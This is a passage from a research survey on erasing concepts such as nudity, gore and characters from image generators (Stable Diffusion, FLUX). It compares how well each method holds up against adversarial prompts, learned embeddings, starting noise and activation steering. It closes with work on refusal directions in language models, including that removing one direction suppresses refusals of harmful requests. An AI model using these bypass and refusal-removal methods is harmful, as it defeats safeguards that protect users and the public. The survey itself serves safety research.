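AEGIS combines adversarial training with its optimised vector and limits the damage by keeping the generator's weights close to their original values. It lowered the attack success rate for nudity to 8.5 per cent with UnlearnDiff and 12.1 per cent with P4D, with an FID of 17.4. Projection can also supplement adversarial training. When Chen and colleagues removed 20 residual directions from a STEREO model, the success rate of their own search fell from 21.7 to 6.7 per cent, so a linear edit blocked some attacks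 that STEREO had not.

### Whether repeated expansion converges

Repeated projection must eventually end, because each round removes at least one of 768 dimensions, but it is useful only if the concept disappears well before everything else does. Chen and colleagues tested this by projecting churches out of Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any other edit. The success rate of their search fell from 100 per cent to 80 per cent when they removed 10 directions, 47 per cent when they removed 100 and 10 per cent when they removed 200. So even an ordinary object was spread over far more directions than a short list of synonyms would suggest.

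The later directions in a residual subspace were also spread over more words. For nudity, 1,455 words accounted for 90 per cent of the squared weights in the first direction, compared with 2,062 in the hundredth. Deleting each further direction is therefore likely to affect a wider range of harmless words, with no clear point at which the unwanted concept ends.

Retraining appears to converge faster for narrow concepts, and Nguyen and colleagues' cosine measurements support this. If every pair of recovered vectors had a similarity of 0.35, the cosine between a new vector and the span of three earlier ones would be about 0.46. The measured average was above 0.6, so the later vectors must have repeated more of what the earlier ones contained. By the fifth round, textual inversion seemed unable to recover the celebrities, Van Gogh, Grumpy Cat or the golf ball. Some other concepts were still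 partly recognisable, but erasing the first three vectors together had also disabled the later ones.

Retraining has no comparable guarantee of finishing, since each round changes the model and could open a new route to the concept. RECE and PARSE limit their rounds for practical reasons, and reaching those limits does not prove that no route remains. A developer can only observe that a particular search no longer succeeds, which may mean that the search is too weak.

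Yin and colleagues show that the success of erasure depends heavily on the quality of the search used in training. Their method, S-GRACE, retrains the text encoder over four rounds, using a search that takes little compute because it relies on a single noisy image. When the search looked only for vectors that matched this image, the UnlearnDiff attack still recovered nudity 73.9 per cent of the time after training. Adding a term that kept the vectors close in meaning to the erased word lowered the rate to 12.7 per cent. Doubling the number of vectors per round then lowered it only to 12.0 per cent and raised the FID from 15.0 to 16.0. Textual inversion, which searches more thoroughly, still succeeded 59.9 per cent of the time, so the small gain from doubling the vectors did not mean that the process had converged.

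The search can also fail to find a concept, whether little or much of it remains. S-GRACE had almost completely erased the concepts of churches and Van Gogh after two rounds, so the vectors from later rounds no longer resembled them. For violence and illegal activity, the vectors missed the concept in every round, although much of it remained. After training, the UnlearnDiff attack still succeeded 37.6 per cent of the time for violence and 73.5 per cent for illegal activity.

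## Whether the image generator still knows a removed concept

When a search for adversarial prompts fails, either the generator can no longer draw the concept or the search was too weak to find a prompt that works. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, 2025) tried to distinguish these cases by giving edited models half-finished pictures and extra noise as well as optimised inputs.

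### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues describe two ways an edit could stop a model from drawing churches. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit changes how the prompt steers the picture, so the word "church" no longer leads to a church, though the generator could still draw one. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes pictures of churches less likely whatever the prompt. The word "church" still steers the generator as before, but it draws the nearest thing it can.

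Bayes' rule makes the difference clearer:

odds of a church given a cue = odds without the cue × strength of the cue

A cue's strength is how many times more likely it is to accompany a picture of a church than a picture of anything else. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the pictures a generator draws without a prompt shows a church, and the word "church" has a strength of 100,000. Prompting with that word then gives odds of about 100 to 1 in favour of a church. Avoidance might cut the word's strength to 1, so that only 1 picture in 1,000 shows a church. But a rough outline of a steeple, also with a strength of 100,000, would still give odds of about 100 to 1.

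Destruction might instead reduce the share of unprompted pictures that show a church to 1 in a billion. The word alone or the steeple alone would then produce a church in about 1 in 10,000 pictures. But if the two cues were independent, using both would make the odds 10 to 1 in favor of a church, so destruction is a matter of degree.

UCE and RECE should be close to pure avoidance, because they change only how the generator processes the prompt. If the two models of erasure are right, both methods should fail to block a concept introduced by something other than the prompt.

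### Seven methods under three kinds of test

Lu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to test both methods, STEREO, and two versions of ESD. STEREO erases a collection of vectors that revive the concept. ESD-x retrains the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u retrains other parts of the generator. The remaining two methods aim more directly to destroy the model's knowledge of the concept. Gradient ascent trains the model to make pictures of the concept less likely. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction.

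The team erased ten objects, including churches, chainsaws and garbage trucks, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. They used three kinds of probe:

- **Input search.** Textual inversion and UnlearnDiff look for inputs that bring the concept back.
- **Visual context.** In one test, the original model carries out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model finishes the picture. In another, the edited model fills in a blank square in the middle of a picture of the concept.
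- **Added noise.** Extra random noise after each step lets the picture drift away from the path the edit would normally produce. The team generated 24 pictures per prompt in this way and kept the one that CLIP matched best to the concept.

The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object. The last column gives this percentage for things the erasure should not have affected.

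| Method | Ordinary prompt | Textual inversion | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
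| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods look successful on ordinary prompts. But when the unedited model supplied the first ten steps, UCE's model still produced a recognisable object 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for the unedited model alone. The three methods that change only cross-attention produced recognisable objects most often, as the idea of avoidance predicts.

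These visual tests matter for the question of directions because the generator has two inputs at every step, the prompt embedding and the noisy grid. Projection can remove a church from the prompt embedding, but it can't alter the grid, where the outline of a church may already be present after ten steps. No edit to the prompt vectors can stop the generator from using that outline.

The results for RECE and STEREO also show why one kind of test isn't enough. UnlearnDiff revived the object only 7.2 per cent of the time against RECE, but RECE's model finished the half-formed objects in 45.4 per cent of cases. STEREO resisted both input searches and the five-step pictures, but its completion rate rose from 3.2 to 21.2 per cent when the original model supplied ten steps instead of five.

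Finishing a half-formed picture may not show that a model still knows the concept, because any competent generator might finish a church once the walls and steeple were in place. The ideal control would be a model that had never seen a church, which Lu and colleagues didn't have. The model produced by gradient ascent is a partial substitute. It finished only 3.2 per cent of the objects, although the classifier still recognised 52.2 per cent of its unrelated pictures. A half-formed picture therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will finish the object, and general damage to the model can't account for all of the drop.

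The results of the other two probes are harder to interpret. For UCE, most of the rise under added noise came from ordinary randomness, since a standard random sampler already produced the object 18.3 per cent of the time. Extra noise had a larger effect on ESD-u, raising the rate from 13.8 to 27.7 per cent. In the test with the blank square, the classifier detected the object in 62 to 69 per cent of pictures for every method, but it was applied to the whole picture, and the square covered only about a fifth of it. The CLIP score inside the square is more useful, and was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for Task Vector and 22.7 for STEREO. Task Vector, which had resisted textual inversion, could still fill in a recognisable part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

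Lu and colleagues also found that, as they strengthened the edit, gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to settle on one consistent substitute for the erased concept, while the two versions of ESD produced varied pictures, much like those the generator draws without a prompt. These results fit the two models of erasure, although they warn that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent substitute too.

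The published version of the study adds a fourth probe, in which a small classifier steers the noisy grid towards the concept. This probe found traces of the concept even in models that had resisted the other three. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

The three methods that best resisted textual inversion also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. STEREO scored 52.8 per cent on those concepts, compared with 75.0 for UCE, which supports the less favourable of the earlier estimates of how much STEREO harms ordinary images.

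### Learned embeddings and starting noise

*M-ErasureBench* (2025) tested a wider range of inputs on fewer methods. Weng, Liao and colleagues used ESD, UCE and Receler to erase ten everyday classes, such as dogs, ships and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They compared text prompts with embeddings learned by textual inversion and with starting noise computed by running the denoising process backwards from a picture of the concept. Denoising from that noise tends to lead back to the picture.

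The table gives the percentage of images in which an object detector found the erased concept. The unedited model scored 96.1 per cent on ordinary prompts. "Edited" and "original" refer to the model used to prepare the input, but the edited model always generated the final image.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompts | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
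| Learned embedding, edited | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Learned embedding, original | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Starting noise, edited, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Starting noise, original, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Starting noise, original, concept named | 39.5 | 34.7 | 28.0 |

Receler's adversarial training protected it against text prompts and against embeddings learned on the original model. It gave little protection against attacks through the starting noise, as we would expect if the training mainly changed how the model responds to text.

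The rates above 90 per cent with an empty prompt are weak evidence that the generator retains the concept, because running a process backwards and then forwards should return roughly the same picture whatever the picture shows. The rates for UCE, 94.9 and 95.2 per cent, are nearly identical, probably because the edit hardly affects an empty prompt, so the edited and original models behave alike. The last row is more informative because the prompt and the noise have opposing effects. When the prompt named the concept, all three edits were meant to steer the model away from it, but noise prepared on the original model still raised the rates by 13 to 16 percentage points above those for ordinary prompts. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, likewise found that suitable starting noise can lead edited models to draw erased concepts in high quality.

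A defence against this route has to act on the grid. Weng and colleagues' safeguard, IRECE, uses cross-attention to find the part of the grid associated with the concept and replaces it with fresh noise partway through denoising. In the hardest test, with noise from the edited model and an empty prompt, IRECE lowered the rate from 92.9 to 35.1 per cent for ESD, from 94.9 to 54.4 for UCE and from 94.4 to 42.2 for Receler. But like SAFREE, it is easy to remove from a downloaded model.

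### Restoring a concept from inside the generator

A third way to bypass the prompt is to change the generator's activations, the vectors that its layers pass to one another. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, used sparse autoencoders to find features that responded to a concept in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but did so more weakly after an edit to remove it. They combined 30 such features into fixed directions at three places in the generator, then added these directions to the edited model's activations without changing its weights or the prompt.

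They counted a concept as recovered if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than with random features. By this standard, they recovered objects and nudity in 26 of 28 combinations of concept and erasure method, but styles and copyrighted characters or logos in only 14 of 39. These totals are generous because they use the better result from two versions of the test on the same scenes. In a new test on cats erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for random features. That difference was too small to count as recovery by the team's standard, and the detector could also respond to cat fur without a cat. However, when three people judged a separate sample, they agreed that 10 of 20 images showed a cat in the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for random features.

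The low rate for styles doesn't necessarily mean the edits removed styles more thoroughly. The sparse features restored styles in 24 per cent of images, while a simpler direction, the average difference between activations with and without the concept, restored them in 37 per cent. Both methods may be poor at finding what remains of a style.

The directions came from the original model and could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. The edited model may therefore be using knowledge it kept, information the directions supplied, or both. Shi, Wei and colleagues leave open how much the model retains. The experiment is good evidence that a direction for cats can still steer the generator, but it can't establish that the edit left the generator's knowledge of cats intact.

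Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, tried to measure what remains as a probability. The method adds a push u_t to the noise prediction at each denoising step and looks for the smallest total push that makes the concept appear. Under ideal conditions, a classical result in probability theory gives

smallest average value of ½ Σ‖u_t‖² = −ln P

where P is the probability that the model would draw the concept without any push. If a model draws a church once in 1,000 pictures, the cost is ln 1,000, or 6.9. A concept that the model still draws often costs almost nothing to reach.

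The estimates for Stable Diffusion 1.4 are far from these ideal values. For nudity after ESD, Zhu estimated a cost of 75.5, which would make nudity practically impossible to generate, but a detector found it in 9.8 per cent of ordinary samples, which corresponds to a cost of 2.3. Zhu therefore relies only on the rankings. In all 18 comparisons between two methods for erasing the same concept, the concept appeared less often after the method with the higher estimated cost.

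Zhu interprets a high cost as deep removal, but the estimates keep the concept's name in the prompt, so a model that only steers away from the name could also score highly. RECE had the highest cost for nudity, at 224.5, although it changes only keys and values. For objects, Lu and colleagues easily got around RECE using half-formed pictures. The measure seems better at predicting what users will see than at showing whether a concept has been destroyed or is only being avoided.

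### When blocking prompts is enough

A company that keeps the model on its own computers may care only about what users see. Those users can't add directions to the activations or start from a grid of their choice. Weng and colleagues themselves say that full access to an edited model is rarely realistic. If people can only type, an edit that reliably stops their prompts from producing the concept is good enough, even if the generator could still draw it from a half-finished picture.

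This argument fails if the service also accepts pictures. Weng and colleagues point out that image editing often starts by converting an uploaded picture into noise. An ordinary editing tool could therefore supply the visual context that a text-only service would exclude. Letting users upload learned embeddings would create a similar problem. Even a text-only service remains open to adversarial prompts. In *M-ErasureBench*, these prompts doubled UCE's rate but had no effect on Receler's, so a hosted service has good reason to choose a method trained against them.

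The edit must also work on ordinary prompts, and some edits don't. Zhu generated 1,500 images from each edited version of Stable Diffusion 1.4. A classifier found churches in 85.9 per cent of images after UCE and 7.0 per cent after RECE. For nudity, the rates were 16.4 and 1.4 per cent, and even the lower rate would mean 14,000 failures in a million such requests. UCE's developers had reported only 8.4 per cent for churches, so the result must depend heavily on the settings or the implementation, and a company would need to test its own edited model.

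The choice of test prompts matters just as much. Safe Latent Diffusion, which leaves the weights unchanged, produced nudity in 14.1 per cent of images for the relevant I2P prompts and in 85.5 per cent for prompts that explicitly asked for it, only slightly below the unedited model's 88.2 per cent. A hosted service can reduce the remaining failures by checking images before users receive them.

A company that publishes the weights can't enforce such checks or restrict the inputs. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) and *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) both found that brief further training can restore erased concepts.

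## Newer image models with other text encoders and joint attention

Most of these experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, where deleting a direction from the prompt embedding also removes that direction's contribution to every key and value. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, both from 2024, don't have this property. They use an additional text encoder, and they keep updating the text vectors while they generate the image.

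### How joint attention works

Stable Diffusion 3.5 combines vectors from CLIP with vectors from T5, a language model that Google trained on text alone. *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as having 24 transformer blocks. Each block processes 154 or 333 text vectors together with 4,096 image vectors for a 1024-by-1024 picture. FLUX.1 takes its sequence of text vectors from T5 and uses CLIP only for one summary vector.

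Each block computes queries, keys and values for the text (T) and the image (I), then joins them into one sequence:

Q = [Q_T; Q_I], K = [K_T; K_I], V = [V_T; V_I]

The attention formula is the same as before, but every position can now draw on every other, so text positions also draw on the image. The block adds the results to the existing vectors and passes them on. As *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) points out, the text vectors therefore come to contain information about the unfinished picture.

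Joint attention could undo a deletion. Suppose the first of two numbers represents a dog, and an edit has removed it from a text vector, leaving (0, 1). Another word in the prompt has still produced a dog's outline, and the image position there has the value (1, 0). If the text position gives 70 per cent of its attention to its own value, (0, 1), and 30 per cent to the image position, the output is (0.3, 0.7). Adding this to the text vector gives (0.3, 1.7), which restores some of the dog before the next block. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a partly formed dog can influence the rest of the image but not the prompt embedding.

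FLUX.1 still has key and value matrices for text. Its 19 dual-stream blocks have separate matrices for text and image, while its 38 single-stream blocks use the same matrices for both, a distinction that *Untwisting RoPE* (2026) explains. But after the first block, the vectors entering these matrices depend on the image and the denoising step, so an engineer can't use UCE's method of taking a fixed vector for "dog" and solving for a new matrix.

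In *GEM*, Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore applied UCE to the layers through which text enters FLUX.1. This is still a linear edit to the prompt embedding, but any guarantee that linear probes can't detect the concept applies only to the output of those layers, because the later blocks are nonlinear. They couldn't apply UCE to Stable Diffusion 3 because it combines the T5 and CLIP embeddings before the corresponding layer.

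These models also predict a velocity (the difference between the finished picture and the starting noise) instead of the noise itself. This is a smaller obstacle, because methods such as ESD can use the velocity in place of the noise prediction.

### How T5 and CLIP differ

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EraseAnything++* that older edits transfer badly partly because of the new text encoder. They encoded the word "nude" with T5 and looked for the closest words in its vocabulary. The top three were "lean", "deer" and "girl".

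Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, had tried the same kind of search with a direction in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*. They averaged the differences between 50 pairs of prompts with and without nudity. In CLIP's vocabulary, the five words closest to this direction were all related to nudity. In T5's, they were "matter", "taking", "according", "leader" and "discipline". Jiang and colleagues attribute the contrast to CLIP being trained to match captions with pictures, which groups words by the appearance of what they describe, while T5 was trained on text and represents words in the context of a sentence.

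These searches are a good reason not to use T5 similarity to compile a list of related words. But they are weak evidence that T5's space lacks a direction for nudity, because single words are unusual inputs for an encoder that relies on context. The searches also didn't test whether moving along such a direction changes the generated image. Park and colleagues found much the same trade-off between coverage and selectivity in T5 as in two CLIP-type encoders.

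T5 and CLIP also distribute a concept differently across the prompt. Unlike CLIP, T5 has no causal mask, so every word can influence every other. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uni-AdaVD*, tested this by zeroing the value vectors at some positions. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, zeroing the content words removed Snoopy, while zeroing the end markers worked better for nudity. In FLUX, neither approach reliably removed the concept. The evidence is a few example pictures. The Snoopy result also contrasts with Yu and colleagues' finding that Stable Diffusion 1.4 still drew a dog when they blanked every word position.

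Because T5 spreads a concept across several vectors, Zhou and colleagues average the vectors for all the words in the target phrase and use the result at every position. T5's output is also about 18 times as large as CLIP's, with up to 256 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, so methods that search for adversarial inputs during training need much more computation.

### The remaining link between words and attention

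Fan and colleagues also attribute the poor transfer to FLUX's lack of cross-attention layers, which ESD, UCE and MACE were designed around. Versions adapted for FLUX tend to remove a concept only partly. FLUX's attention matrix still has a column for each text position, showing how strongly every other position attends to it. The column for "soccer", for example, highlights the part of the picture that shows soccer.

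Fan and colleagues call this a linear relationship between text embeddings and attention maps. This is true in the limited sense that, for a fixed image query, the attention score is a linear function of the text key. But softmax makes the final weights nonlinear, and the keys in later blocks are not linear functions of the prompt embedding. They illustrate the relationship with attention maps and give no correlation coefficient. The maps are better evidence that words correspond to columns than that concepts correspond to directions.

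Setting a word's column to zero removed the concept for simple prompts. But it failed when the prompt misspelt the word, because the tokenizer then produced different tokens and the edit zeroed the wrong columns.

Jiang and colleagues found that trained erasures have a similar effect. In models edited with several methods, attention to the unwanted word faded as denoising went on. They conclude that every erasure that works on FLUX suppresses attention at particular token positions. But the attention maps cover only a few prompts, and attention to a word like "football" may fade because the image no longer contains a football for it to match. They also showed that erased FLUX models can be made to produce the removed concepts again.

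Zhou and colleagues' examples suggest why suppressing attention may leave a concept intact. When they swapped the values between a cat prompt and a dog prompt in FLUX, the animal changed, but swapping the keys made little difference. Yet *EraseAnything++* and *GEM* both retrain the queries and keys, which determine where attention goes, rather than the values it passes on. Jiang and colleagues avoided training the value matrices in their experiments because it was numerically unstable.

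### Erasure results on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3

Grebe and colleagues compared adapted versions of ESD, UCE and Concept Ablation with three methods designed for newer models: EraseAnything (the predecessor of *EraseAnything++*), EraseFlow and their own GEM. GEM compares the edited model's velocity prediction for an unwanted prompt with two predictions from the original model, one for the same prompt and one for a safe substitute. If d_safe and d_unsafe are the distances to these predictions, training minimises

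max(0, d_safe − η d_unsafe)

For nudity, η is 1, so the loss reaches zero once the new prediction is at least as close to the safe prediction as to the unsafe one. Like CALM, GEM moves a vector across a boundary instead of deleting a component.

The table gives the percentage of FLUX.1 [dev] images in which a detector found nudity. Direct requests are simple prompts that name the concept. FID measures how much the edited model's images for ordinary captions differ from the unedited model's.

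| Method | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | Direct requests | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 63.9 | 77 | 0 |
| ESD | 17.6 | 62.1 | 56 | 4.1 |
| UCE | 18.7 | 55.4 | 73 | 2.5 |
| Concept Ablation | 12.4 | 47.2 | 53 | 8.1 |
| EraseAnything | 17.7 | 48.4 | 42 | 3.8 |
| EraseFlow | 9.8 | 42.5 | 42 | 8.3 |
| GEM | 6.8 | 28.8 | 10 | 8.2 |

UCE had little effect, even on direct requests. GEM removed most nudity but changed ordinary pictures more than UCE did. Gore was harder to remove. On detailed prompts that mentioned blood, GEM lowered the share of disturbing images from 83.9 to 50.8 per cent, while UCE lowered it only to 79.8 per cent.

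Part of UCE's weakness came from the choice of words to erase. When Grebe and colleagues erased a phrase containing several terms for nudity instead of a single term, UCE's rate fell from 55.4 to 45.6 per cent on Ring-A-Bell and from 18.7 to 14.7 per cent on I2P. It didn't improve on direct requests.

For narrow concepts, by contrast, every method reduced recognition of the erased person or character to 2 per cent or less, except EraseFlow, which left the cartoon character Stitch in 8 per cent of images. The next table shows how often the language model Gemini still recognised three other people or characters of the same kind. Before the edits, it had recognised them in every image.

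| Method | Albert Einstein erased | Angela Merkel erased | Stitch erased | Son Goku erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 54.7 | 68.3 | 91.7 | 70.7 |
| UCE | 77.3 | 73.0 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| EraseFlow | 58.0 | 16.7 | 86.0 | 67.7 |
| GEM | 83.0 | 74.7 | 93.0 | 77.0 |

UCE was the best method overall for removing characters, although Grebe and colleagues gave it no list of concepts to preserve. A linear edit at the point where text enters a joint-attention model can thus remove a named character while sparing similar ones. Every prompt named the character, so the test doesn't show whether a description could still produce the character after the edit.

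In a smaller test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GEM reduced recognition of Stitch to 2 per cent and kept recognition of other characters at 90.0 per cent. ESD reduced recognition of Stitch to 6 per cent and kept the others at 82.7 per cent. EraseFlow removed Stitch completely but left recognition of the others at only 30.7 per cent. It was also hard to control, because recognition of Stitch dropped from about 77 per cent to zero between the 14th and 15th rounds of training.

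Other teams report quite different results for UCE on FLUX.1. Fan and colleagues found that it reduced the number of exposed body parts detected on I2P from 605 to 173, but badly damaged ordinary images, raising the FID from 21.3 to 30.7. Their own method reduced the count to 182 with an FID of 21.7. In tests by Li and colleagues, UCE roughly halved a nudity detector's score, from 0.359 to 0.167, and raised the FID only from 19.8 to 21.0. UCE has no exact counterpart in FLUX.1, so the teams may have edited different layers or used different strengths, and results for "UCE on FLUX" are hard to interpret without those details.

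### Directions inside the blocks

Li and colleagues looked for a useful direction inside the image generator instead of in the prompt embedding. They first added random noise to the output of one block at a time. Noise in early blocks made the picture unrecognisable, and noise in late blocks changed only fine details. Noise in middle blocks changed the main subject, such as a celebrity's face.

They then took the text vectors for an unwanted concept and a safe one from a middle block, partway through denoising, and subtracted one from the other. Adding this difference to the text vectors in the early and middle blocks steered the picture towards the safe concept. The same vector worked at every denoising step.

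Adding a single direction vector lowered the nudity score in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.739 to 0.220, compared with 0.296 for a negative prompt. In FLUX.1, it lowered the score from 0.359 to 0.023, while a negative prompt didn't help. These results show that a single direction can steer a joint-attention model even on a broad concept. They don't show that the direction isolates nudity, because the method adds a vector and deletes nothing.

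*SafeRoPE* (2026) splits each query and key in selected attention heads of FLUX.1 into a part inside a low-dimensional unsafe subspace and a part outside it, then rotates only the part inside.

### Projection in current models

Many newer models have replaced T5 and CLIP with general-purpose language models. *InGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, tested a safeguard on five of these: FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, HunyuanImage-2.1, InternVL-U, Qwen-Image-2512 and Z-Image-Turbo. Most of the five use text encoders from the Qwen family.

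The safeguard first uses a small neural network to grade, from the prompt embedding, the risk that the image will contain sexual content, gore or any of five protected cartoon characters. It blocks the most dangerous prompts and edits the embeddings of other risky ones. A second classifier then examines the partly generated image and can stop the generation.

The edit builds on SAFREE, with three main changes:

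- **It encodes the prompt again for each token it tests.** SAFREE leaves out one vector, but the remaining vectors may still contain information about that word. *InGuard* replaces the token before encoding, which removes this information.
- **It deletes the unwanted subspace last.** SAFREE's second projection can restore part of the concept, as in the earlier example with a prompt along (1, 1). *InGuard* reverses the order and would leave (0, 1).
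- **It edits tokens by degrees.** A token exactly at the threshold moves halfway towards its projected version, and tokens further above it move almost all the way.

The team applied both methods to the same prompts, all of which the first classifier had flagged. The table shows the percentage of unsafe pictures that each method made safe and the percentage of harmless pictures whose meaning it changed.

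| Model | SAFREE: made safe | InGuard: made safe | SAFREE: harmless changed | InGuard: harmless changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 49.2 | 67.0 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 46.7 | 55.9 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 21.4 | 29.9 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 58.2 | 67.6 | 10.0 | 4.9 |
| InternVL-U | 29.2 | 54.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

*InGuard* did better on every model, but its projection still left between a third and 70 per cent of the unsafe pictures unsafe. The complete system, which adds two classifiers, had a safety rate of 97.9 to 98.8 per cent with blocked requests counted as safe, so the classifiers must provide much of the protection.

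The first classifier graded sexual content correctly for 93 to 94 per cent of prompts, so the embeddings contain information about risk. But the classifier is a nonlinear network, so its accuracy doesn't show that a linear probe could extract the same information.

### What remains unmeasured

Robustness is the largest gap. The adversarial prompts in Grebe and colleagues' comparison were optimised against older versions of Stable Diffusion, and they did not test GEM against deliberate attempts to bypass it. Prompts optimised against older models transfer unevenly to newer ones. On an unprotected FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, *InGuard* found sexual content in 52.8 per cent of images for Ring-A-Bell prompts but only 1.2 per cent for MMA-Diffusion prompts, so a low rate on the MMA-Diffusion prompts would be almost no evidence that a safeguard works. Grebe and colleagues also left out STEREO and Receler,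 two of the more robust methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, because the methods or their existing code didn't work on the newer models.

Nobody has yet established how many directions a concept occupies in the text vectors after joint attention has mixed them with the image, or how quickly a deleted direction returns. Park and colleagues analysed only T5's output, before this mixing. Lu and colleagues ran their tests with half-finished pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Repeating those tests on joint-attention models would be especially informative, because in these models the picture can change the text vectors.

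Tests of side effects are also limited. Grebe and colleagues checked only three neighbouring concepts for each person or character. They suggest testing harmless prompts close to the erased concept. For example, after removing nudity, one could prompt for a surfer at the beach and check whether the model still draws suitable clothing.

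## Controlling language models through directions

Language models also compute with long vectors, and researchers have tried to steer them by editing those vectors along particular directions. A chat model turns a prompt into one vector per token. Each layer adds to these vectors, called activations, and the model predicts the next token from the result. Refusal is the best-studied target for steering, because developers train chat models to decline harmful requests and a refusal is easy to recognise in the output.

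### Whether one direction controls refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues argued that a single direction controls refusal. Adding it to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it suppressed refusals of harmful ones. These results suggest that the direction is both sufficient and necessary for refusal.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found many directions that control refusal. They searched for cones. A cone contains all combinations of a few perpendicular directions with no negative weights. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) both strengthen refusal, the cone between them contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8), because a negative weight could weaken refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Control weakened as they added dimensions, though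 less quickly in larger Qwen models, whose longer activation vectors may leave room for more such directions.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Deleting one direction leaves the activations' component along any perpendicular direction unchanged at that layer, but later layers are nonlinear and can change it. When Wollschläger and colleagues deleted one refusal direction, a perpendicular refusal direction also became weaker in later layers. They then searched for pairs in which deleting either direction left the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions nearly met this standard and still affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, their effects added up, which suggests that they act through partly separate mechanisms.

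A large angle between two directions is, by itself, weak evidence that one direction is insufficient. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) points out that unrelated directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions are nearly perpendicular by default.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested more directly whether one direction is enough to control refusal by comparing subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For refusals that result from safety training, one direction worked about as well as several. But different ways of computing it gave distinct directions with comparable effects, so a direction that is enough may not be the only one. Even five dimensions did not reliably control refusals in general contexts, such as when an instruction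 tells the model to decline every request.

### How different directions can act alike

Chat models also decline requests that are incomplete, that need abilities they lack, or that assume they have a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports directions for 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour. Each direction is the average activation for prompts that call for that response minus the average for harmless prompts. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete requests or missing abilities.

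Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. The team used a test set on which the unsteered model refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. Steering Gemma with any of the directions raised both rates to between 92 and 100 per cent. The directions differed mainly in how they changed the wording of the replies. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced replies about not being human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

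Distinct directions can act alike if they share a component. Suppose s, a and b are perpendicular unit vectors, where s represents refusal in general, a represents missing information and b represents harm. The direction for refusing because of missing information might then be 0.71s + 0.71a, and the direction for refusing because of harm might be 0.71s + 0.71b. Their cosine similarity is 0.5. Adding enough of either direction makes the model refuse because it increases s, while the a or b component affects what the model writes.

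Deleting one direction can have a different effect from deleting another, even when adding either has the same effect. If an activation equals the second direction, projecting out the first leaves 0.35s − 0.35a + 0.71b, which retains half of the general refusal component. Joad and colleagues' deletion results also varied much more than their steering results. Deleting any one of the 11 directions changed at most 14 per cent of refusals of harmful prompts in Gemma, but between 1 and 74 per cent in Qwen-7B.

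Evidence from sparse autoencoders supports the idea of a shared component. Joad and colleagues looked for features that were active more often when the model correctly refused than when it correctly complied. A small group of features recurred across all 11 kinds of refusal, and a larger group appeared in only one or a few. Steering with the features for one kind increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, while steering with random features had much weaker effects.

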